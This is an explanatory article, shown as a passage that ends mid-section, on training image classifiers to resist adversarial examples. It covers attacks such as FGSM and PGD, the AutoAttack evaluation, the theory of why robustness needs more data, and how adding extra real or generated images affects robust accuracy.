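# Data quantity versus data quality in training robust image classifiers

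## What do robustness, data quantity and data quality mean here?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on the same photographs after someone alters them very slightly to cause an error. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples, and a classifier is robust to the extent that it classifies them correctly. One of the most effective ways to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which feeds the network adversarial examples throughout training.

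Adversarial training works better with more images. Since about 2021, many of the extra images have come from generative models, which can supply tens of millions of them. Generated images differ in how realistic they are, whether their labels are right and how much a network gains from each one. Anyone with limited computing power therefore has to choose between making more images and making better ones.

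### A small attack on one image

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what has become the standard illustration. They took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and gave it to a network called GoogLeNet. For every pixel value they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Then they moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

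$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The amount ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph showed a panda, and a person cannot notice the change, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts that the network classified the altered version as a gibbon.

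Such a small change can have a large effect because an image contains thousands of values, and each shift moves the network's internal sums slightly in the same direction. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, shifting every input by ε has a total effect of εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same.

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In the most common one, the attacker knows the network completely and may change every pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation limit. This is a bound in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest single change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted limits of 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows each value to move by up to eight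 steps. Researchers choose these limits so that the correct label should stay the same.

### Training against attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

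The inner problem is the attacker's: find the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the trainer's: choose parameters θ for which the loss stays low, on average over images and labels, even after that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a step like the one above:

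$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the limit and takes a step of size α. The operation Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge, and the next step starts from there.

Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven such steps at ε = 8/255, had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. At the same ε, it scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Training for robustness thus lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the network's measured robustness varied by about ten points with the strength of the attack.

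Most of the experiments with generated images use a variant called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into errors it would make anyway and errors on images that lie too close to a decision boundary, the line where its answer changes from one class to another. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

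$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the network's output f(x) on an image and its output on the worst nearby version x′. The weight β (1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation) sets the balance between them. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255) rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The second term does not contain the label y, so unlabelled images can also contribute to it.

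Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the computation in forward passes, where one forward pass runs an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation, so the total is 3. An attack step takes a forward pass and a smaller backward pass that computes gradients for the image alone, about 2 together, so ten attack steps take 20. One more forward pass computes the output on the unaltered image, with which the attack compares its results. The TRADES loss then takes two forward passes, and the backward pass through both versions of the image is equivalent to 4. The total is 27, nine times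 that of an ordinary step.

### Datasets, networks and tests

CIFAR-10 consists of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: six animals and four vehicles. SVHN contains similarly small images of digits from house numbers. ImageNet in its usual form has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes at much higher resolution, and adversarial training on it takes far more compute. The usual network for the two small datasets is a WideResNet. The first number in a name like WRN-28-10 is the depth in layers, and the second is how many times wider the layers are than in the basic design. Bartoldson and colleagues used models ranging from WRN-28-4, with 6 million parameters, to WRN-82-16, with 316 million.

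Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Checking every change is computationally infeasible, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. Weak attacks made many early defences seem far more robust than they were.

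Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these overestimates to PGD itself. Its fixed step size is often a poor choice, and with the usual loss the gradient can shrink to zero when a network is very confident, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two. For 13 models, the difference was more than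 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, though a specially designed attack may still do better.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its organisers exclude networks that give zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each test image, because these features often obstruct attacks without making the network more robust. They also mark entries that use extra data, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage. The mark refers to images from outside the dataset, so an early entry that used a million generated images did not carry it. The best CIFAR-10 scores are still well below accuracy on unaltered images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% at ε = 8/255, compared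 with 93.68% on unaltered images.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generated images in this field come from diffusion models, which are neural networks that remove noise. Developers add random noise to real images, in amounts ranging from a trace to enough to hide the image completely, and train the network to estimate the original from the noisy version. To make a new image, they start from pure noise. The network estimates what clean image might lie behind it, the program moves the noisy image part of the way toward that estimate, and the two repeat this with the slightly cleaner result. Each round is a *sampling step*. More steps usually give a better image and always require more computation. A class-conditional model also takes a class as input, so a user can ask for a horse.

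### Two senses of quantity

"More data" can mean more *unique images* (different pictures available for training) or more *training draws* (times the training procedure shows the network a picture). An experiment can change one while holding the other fixed. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept each CIFAR-10 epoch at 50,000 draws, whether they had generated one million images or fifty million. At the mixing ratio they used with one million, 15,000 of the draws come from the original images and 35,000 from the generated ones.

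Training for 400 epochs with one million generated images involves 20 million draws, in which each original image appears about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. Wang and colleagues' most robust network was trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images and a larger share of generated draws, so each generated image appeared less than twice on average. Extra unique images thus replace repetitions. Repetition is a particular problem in adversarial training because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while still rising on the training images.

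In the runs behind Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws, however, the network saw nearly every image once, so the number of unique images rose with the number of draws. Their "dataset size" therefore measures added images and added training together, and their results do not translate directly into those of Wang and colleagues.

### Three senses of quality

The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It describes how closely a whole set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. To compute it, one passes both sets through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 internal values (features) for each image. One then takes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these features for the real set (r) and the generated set (g), and compares them as though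 both followed a normal distribution:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero. Heusel and colleagues damaged images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily as the damage got worse. FID also depends on the number of sampling steps. With one diffusion model, Bartoldson and colleagues obtained an FID of 35.54 from five steps, 6.79 from seven and 1.82 from twenty. When FIDs are low, the differences are hard to see. Wang and colleagues compared an older model with an FID of 3.17 and a newer one with 1.97, and called their images visually indistinguishable.

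FID has well-known defects. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until their mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The noise scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs. The photographs scored so high because FID is biased upwards in small samples. In Chen's tests on CIFAR-10, two sets of real images scored 24.3 with 2,000 images each and 1.99 with 25,000 each. FID values are therefore comparable only at equal sample sizes. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) also cites a constructed case in which FID consistently ranks two distributions wrongly even with 50,000 samples.

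Diffusion models do not produce optimised noise, so other gaps in FID matter more for training. FID is calculated without labels, so a set with every label wrong would keep its score. It also does not measure whether generated images copy training images, as *DPImageBench* (2025) points out, so a generator that reproduced its training set would score very well but add no new pictures. Inception's features respond weakly to texture and sharpness, according to *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), and such fine detail may matter to a network that must withstand small pixel changes. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes a more direct test by Ravuri and Vinyals in 2019, who trained classifiers on generated images alone, tested them on real ones and found large deficits that FID had not revealed.

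FID does not measure whether labels are correct, so a realistic image of a cat labelled "dog" can score well and still be a bad training example. People labelled the CIFAR-10 images, but nobody checks the labels of fifty million generated ones. Each generated image's label is either the class requested from a class-conditional model, as in Wang and colleagues' work, or a pseudo-label that a trained classifier assigns afterwards.

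The remaining sense of quality is the usefulness of an individual image, which depends on the network and on what it has already seen. Another typical frog image may add little for a network that already withstands attacks on thousands of them. An image near the class boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, may help more, or may do harm if it is truly ambiguous. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) similarly distinguishes FID, which measures the closeness of whole distributions, from the accuracy of a classifier trained on the images, which is sensitive to outliers and to samples near the class boundary. Selecting images can also improve one kind of quality while reducing another. For their smaller CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and colleagues generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top fifth in each class. This filter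 probably removes many mislabeled images, but it may also remove useful ones near the boundary.

### The question

A fair comparison of data quantity and data quality holds the network and the total computation fixed, then measures how much robust accuracy improves, in points, when computation is used to generate more images or better ones. Each new unique image requires its own sampling steps and then replaces a repeated one in training. A better image requires more sampling steps, a better generator, or generating several candidates and discarding most of them.

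Headline results rarely allow that comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 that reached 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 with one million generated images, and 67.17% with fifty million. Five repetitions of the smaller run varied by about 0.12 points, so the gain is real. But the larger run also lasted four times as many epochs, used batches four times as large and used a higher proportion of generated images, so we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the gain came from the added images.

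## Why does robust training need more examples, and do extra real images supply them?

The idea that robust classifiers need more data comes from a proof about a much simpler problem than recognising photographs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that a classifier can learn from a single example. They proved that a classifier needs more examples to resist an attacker on the same task, and that the number needed grows with the size of the input.

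### A task that takes one example, until someone attacks

The task has two equally likely classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An "image" x is a list of d numbers, made up of the average image for its class plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

Here θ* is the average image of class +1, −θ* is the average image of class −1, and g is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The entries of θ* are about 1 in size. The noise level σ can be much larger, up to a small constant times the fourth root of d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the fourth root of that is about 7.4. With σ = 5, the noise in each entry is typically about five times as large as the signal.

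Together, though, the entries identify the class almost perfectly. Given one labelled example (x₁, y₁), a classifier can set w = y₁x₁ and label each new image x by the sign of the sum w · x. The d products in this sum that come from θ* all have the correct sign, so they add up to about d. Products of noise with noise have random signs and mostly cancel, so they total about σ²√d. When σ² is well below √d, the signal total is much larger than the noise total. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example then gives at least 99% clean accuracy with high probability.

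The noise in w does little harm on ordinary images because it mostly cancels, but an attacker can make all of it count against the correct class. Moving every entry of x by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by ε times the total absolute value of the entries of w. Those entries are about σ in size because they come from one noisy example, so the change is about 0.8εσd, where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal draw. This change is larger than the signal once εσ exceeds about 1.25.

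Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each entry of w to σ/√n and the damage to about 0.8εσd/√n. The damage is less than d once n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² may grow like √d, the required number of examples grows like ε²√d.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give the exact robust error of any linear classifier in this model:

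$$\text{robust error} = Q\left(\frac{w^\top\theta^* - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds t. Setting ε to zero in the formula gives the clean error. The table applies the formula to typical values of w, with every entry of θ* equal to 1 and ε = 0.25. The noise level is 5 for the smaller input and 15.8 for the larger, which is the same multiple of the fourth root of d in both cases.

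| Input size d | Examples n | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1 | 98.5% | 49% |
| 3,072 | 5 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 307,200 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| 307,200 | 10 | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 307,200 | 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

One example is enough for clean accuracy at either input size. Robust accuracy of about one half takes one example for the smaller input and about ten for the larger, so a hundredfold increase in input size requires about ten times as many examples. A classifier that always answers +1 also reaches one half, without any training examples.

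Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method can need far fewer examples than averaging. Their argument assumes that the entries of θ* are random draws from a normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ* is a somewhat shrunken version of their average, z. Given these examples, new images of class +1 scatter around z, and those of class −1 scatter around −z with the same spread. If every entry of z is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract z from the first group and add it to the second. Both groups then scatter around zero in the same way, so no method can tell them apart. The entries of z remain this small until n reaches roughly ε²√d/log d, and below that number the expected robust error of every method is close to one half or worse. The argument holds for any type of classifier and any amount of computing power.

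### What the proof assumes

In the model, the noise is normal, independent across entries and equally strong in all of them, and nothing is known about θ* in advance. Photographs break both assumptions, because neighbouring pixels are similar and convolutional networks exploit this from the start. The model therefore can't predict how many photographs a robust classifier needs. Five examples are enough for the CIFAR-sized problem in the table, but the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 itself are clearly too few. With photographs, as in the model, small errors in what a classifier has learned can be harmless on ordinary inputs and still add up under attack.

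How much extra data robustness takes depends on the kind of image. Schmidt and colleagues also found a case that needs none. In their second model, every entry is either +1 or −1, and the classes differ in how often each value occurs. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to +1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1, and so becomes robust after one example. A similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed for robustness on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

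In experiments on real datasets, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks needed significantly more images to reach any given level of robust accuracy than to reach the same level of clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, because clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

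### Robust overfitting

Too little data also causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test images after each epoch. Accuracy against ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each update to the network), and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Such a drop is rare in ordinary training, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

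Rice and colleagues found the same decline on every dataset they tried. Robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN and 6.7 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5% under PGD. Wider networks were more robust overall, but their robustness declined just as clearly.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch when it did best on held-out images. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18, early stopping on 1,000 held-out images gave 53.1% accuracy under PGD. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, cutout (which blanks out a patch) and mixup (which blends two images). Without early stopping, none of these exceeded 51.2%. The one method that did clearly better than early stopping alone combined it with the 500,000 extra images that Carmon and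 colleagues had collected, and reached 59.8%.

That result fits the idea that CIFAR-10 is too small for adversarial training, but it doesn't prove that a shortage of data is the whole cause. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that a large enough network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large. Their proof shows only that such networks exist, and training on CIFAR-10 evidently doesn't find them.

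Because of robust overfitting, a network trained to the end on CIFAR-10 alone can lose eight percentage points of robust accuracy that early stopping would have saved, so any comparison with that network exaggerates how much extra images help.

### When more data makes things worse

More examples do not always help, even in theory. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied how an adversarially trained linear classifier performs on unaltered test data as its training set grows. They used two noisy classes like those of Schmidt and colleagues, measured a linear loss, −y(w · x), and capped the size of each weight.

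In this setting, training gives an input the largest permitted weight if its average over the training examples, taken with the sign of the label, is larger than ε in size. Other inputs get zero weight, because the attacker can cancel any smaller average. Suppose that an input's true average μ is below ε. In a small training set, its measured average will sometimes exceed ε in size by luck, more often with the correct sign than the wrong one, so the classifier uses the input and does better on unaltered data. In a large training set, the measured average settles near μ and the classifier drops the input, which is the right choice against an attacker but increases the loss on unaltered data.

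Min and colleagues proved that three things can happen, depending on how ε compares with μ:

- If ε is well below μ, every added example lowers the loss.
- If ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.
- If ε is equal to μ or larger, the loss rises with every added example after a possible early improvement.

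In their simulation with μ = 1 and σ = 2, more data still helped at ε = 0.5. They found a similar split between weak and strong attackers in a two-dimensional problem where they counted errors instead of using a linear loss. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) shows that, in both of Schmidt and colleagues' models, extra data can widen the gap in clean error between a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

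These theorems concern clean performance, so they don't show that more data makes a classifier less robust. They also find that more data hurts clean performance only when the attacker is about as strong as the signal. The usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 leaves the object recognisable, so it is unlikely to exceed the signal in the image as a whole, though it may well exceed the signal in some faint features. In experiments by Carmon and colleagues, clean accuracy rose rather than fell when adversarial training got more images of the right kind.

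### Images without labels

Collecting images is cheap and labelling them is expensive. Carmon and colleagues asked which of the two robust training lacks, and answered first for the Gaussian model. They adjusted it so that n₀ labelled examples give a clean error of at most one third. To bring the robust error down to one in a thousand, it is enough to have

$$n \ge 4\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

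labelled examples. Their theorem is that n₀ labelled examples will also do, if one adds unlabelled examples numbering at least

$$\tilde n \ge 288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

The second number is 72 times the first, but this ratio stays the same as d grows. The theorem holds when ε²√(d/n₀) is above a certain constant, that is, when the input is large compared with the number of labels.

The theorem relies on self-training. The n₀ labelled examples produce a rough classifier, which assigns a pseudo-label to each unlabelled example. The final classifier's weight vector, w, is the average of all the unlabelled examples, each multiplied by its pseudo-label. Wrong pseudo-labels pull this average toward zero. If a third of them are wrong, the true average image is scaled down to about a third of its full size. But shrinking w does not change the sign of w · x, so the classifier's answers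 depend only on the direction of w, which becomes more accurate as noise averages out over more examples.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) gave a more general reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much like the two terms of the TRADES loss, and only the accuracy part needs labels.

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues turned the idea into three steps:

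1. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images. Theirs was a WRN-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy.
2. Use it to give every extra image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true.

Half of each batch came from the 50,000 original images and half from 500,000 extra ones. The whole run used each original image about 100 times and each extra image about ten times.

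### How they chose the 500,000 images

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79,302,017 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, gathered through keyword searches on search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection. Most of the other pictures show none of its ten classes, and the keywords don't reliably indicate what a picture contains.

Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a second WRN-28-10 to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. For the eleventh class, they used a million random pictures whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. The network could tell CIFAR-10 images from other Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy. They then removed every picture that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65,807,640 candidates. For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept the 50,000 candidates that the network assigned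 to it with the highest confidence.

This procedure kept fewer than one candidate in 130, but many of the images it selected as frogs or deer show something else. Carmon and colleagues guessed that 90–95% of the final set was relevant. They chose not to refine it further, partly because some irrelevant images make the experiment more realistic.

### What the extra images added

Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 62.5% at ε = 8/255 against the strongest version of PGD they could tune. The published TRADES network, which is slightly larger, had 55.4% under the same attack. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9% for TRADES. When they trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone with the same settings, it overfitted and reached only 50.8% under PGD. With Zhang and colleagues' settings and early stopping, it reached 54.1%. A fair estimate of the gain from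 the extra images is therefore seven or eight points under PGD. The same images raised the clean accuracy of an ordinary network by only 0.4 points, from 96.0% to 96.4%. One would expect this difference if CIFAR-10 is large enough for clean classification but too small for robust classification.

Accuracy against PGD can overstate a network's robustness, but Carmon and colleagues also trained a version whose robustness they could certify. Certification guarantees, up to a tiny probability of error, that no permitted change to an image alters the network's prediction. At the much smaller limit of 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8% with the extra images, so at least part of the improvement does not depend on the choice of attack.

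SVHN allowed a cleaner test of how much true labels matter, because its 531,000 extra images come with them. A network trained on only the 73,000 core images had a robust accuracy of 75.3% against PGD attacks at ε = 4/255. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it to 86.4%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the images rather than from their true labels. However, the pseudo-labels were unusually accurate, with only 1.6% of them wrong.

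Carmon and colleagues then varied the number of extra CIFAR-10 images by drawing random subsets of the 500,000. Using 100,000 images gave about half of the gain, and adding more brought diminishing returns. With 40,000 extra images the network did worse than with none, probably because they had not adjusted the training settings for so small a set, and they warned against extrapolating the trend for that reason. They did not try more than 500,000 because images further down the ranking are less relevant.

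### Less relevant images

Carmon and colleagues also varied the quality of the extra images while keeping their number at 500,000. They replaced different shares of the selected set with random Tiny Images, which rarely show any CIFAR-10 class, and trained a smaller network (WRN-40-2) on each mixture. Robust accuracy under PGD rose almost steadily with the share of selected images. A set with 80% selected images did about as well as the full selection, and one with 50% still gave a noticeable gain. In adversarial training, half a million random images gave practically no gain but did no harm. In the certified version of the method, networks trained on sets containing 20% or 0% selected images did worse than a network trained without extra images.

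In the Gaussian model, if only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples contain any signal, self-training needs 1/α² times as many examples in total to become robust. That is about 1.6 times as many at α = 0.8, four times at α = 0.5, and a hundred times at α = 0.1. Carmon and colleagues proved that this increase is necessary, although only for their particular method. More examples can therefore make up for poor relevance in this model, but the number needed rises steeply as α falls. The mild loss at 80% in the CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with this.

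### Wrong labels and a different source

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently developed nearly the same method and studied two other defects of extra images, the first of which was wrong labels. They trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, keeping the true labels of 4,000 and corrupting the labels of the other 16,000.

Robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack at ε = 8/255 hardly changed as the share of randomly wrong labels rose from 1% to 20%. With half of the labels wrong, it fell by less than ten points and was still 8.0 points higher than without the 16,000 extra images. Pseudo-labels from a weak classifier are a harder test, because their errors follow a pattern that a network can learn. Robust accuracy still stayed about the same when 7% to 23% of these labels were wrong, and at 48% the extra images added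 6.3 points. In ordinary training, however, each additional point of this label error reduced clean accuracy by about 0.78 points. Uesato and colleagues suggest that extra images mainly teach a network to give stable answers, and that wrong labels do little to disrupt this.

The second defect was that the extra images came from a different source. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under the same attack was about 32%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself raised it to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% that true labels would have given. Adding 32,000 images from a filtered part of Tiny Images instead raised it to only 48.6%, about three quarters of the gain. Both sets were the same size and unlabelled, so the difference of 5.5 points probably came from the images themselves. People had checked the CIFAR-10 images one by one and rejected drawings and pictures with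 several objects.

Uesato and colleagues next added pictures from Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set. They kept the about two million pictures whose search keyword matched a class, ranked them by the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class. The table shows their results for networks of depth 34, with the published TRADES network as the baseline. The MultiTargeted attack tries each wrong class in turn and is much stronger than the 20-step attack.

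| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step attack | Robust, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered robust accuracy by more than four points under either attack and clean accuracy by more than seven. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger set's higher share of unsuitable pictures. A million of the candidates were "dogs", while only about 50,000 were "deer" or "frogs". In the scarce classes, the larger set included every picture above a minimum confidence and repeated some to reach the required number. Carmon and colleagues' set of the same size had worked well, perhaps because they searched the whole collection instead of relying on keywords. But the two groups also used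 different losses, networks and batch sizes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

The last column also gives reason for caution about the benefit of extra images. With 200,000 of them, the advantage over TRADES was 5.07 points under the weaker attack but only 0.77 under the stronger one. Uesato and colleagues reached 56.30% accuracy under the strong attack, but their network was three times as deep, and they had no equally deep network trained without the extra images for comparison.

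### The size of the gap, and where the images came from

A later comparison removed most of that doubt. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that one network architecture reached 57.14% accuracy without extra images and 65.87% with them under AutoAttack, a strong, standard attack, at ε = 8/255. A larger network can't explain the 8.73-point difference because the architecture was the same in both cases.

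Those points came from the choice of images as well as their number. Carmon and colleagues released the 500,000 images that a trained classifier had ranked highest among almost 66 million. The same number of random images from the same collection had produced almost no gain. The experiments with real images therefore support the claim that a large number of suitable images makes a network considerably more robust. They don't show whether all 500,000 were necessary or whether a smaller selection would have done as well.

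Researchers could not simply keep taking images from the same source, Tiny Images. An audit of image collections, *Large image datasets* (2020), identified offensive noun classes in it, and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that some categories were labelled with racist and misogynistic slurs. The creators withdrew the collection in 2020, explaining that with 80 million pictures, each only 32 pixels square, people would have difficulty recognising the content by eye. Later work on CIFAR-10 increasingly used generated images, which need no outside collection.

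## Why can images generated from the training set itself help?

Generated images have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 about as much as half a million real images from Tiny Images did. It is not obvious why, because the Tiny Images photographs were new, whereas a generator trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has no other source of information about frogs or trucks.

### The information objection

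The objection rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let S be the source of the data, here the true distribution of photographs and their labels, and let D be the training set. Let Z be anything that a program computes from D, with or without random numbers. Then

$$I(S; Z) \le I(S; D)$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Z can be a generator, the images it produces or a classifier trained on those images. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to language models that train on their own output. They conclude that such data help only if an outside signal, such as a program that checks answers, brings in new information. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 alone has no such signal.

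Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, give a statistical version of the argument, applied to molecular simulation. They divide the error of an estimate based on generated samples into three parts. The part due to the finite number of samples vanishes as that number grows, but the generator's systematic bias and the uncertainty from its limited training data remain. A generator that only repeated its training data could not improve on them, so any improvement must come from smoothing, in which the generator fills the gaps between training examples according to assumptions built into its design. In one experiment, a diffusion model trained on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation gave estimates as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation, after which generating more samples brought no improvement.

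The inequality limits how much information a training set contains, but a training method may use far less of it. Robust overfitting suggests that adversarial training does, because a network trained to the end on CIFAR-10 loses robustness it had gained earlier from the same images. A generator could then help without adding information, by presenting the content of the 50,000 images in a form the network uses better.

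### Blurry images that still help

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, put this to the test with a method much like that of Carmon and colleagues, but with generated images in place of Tiny Images. They first trained both a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 original images. The classifier then gave pseudo-labels to a large number of images from the generator, and a robust classifier learned from the original and the generated images together. This last step minimises a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

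$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{real}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{generated}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, c(x)) \right]$$

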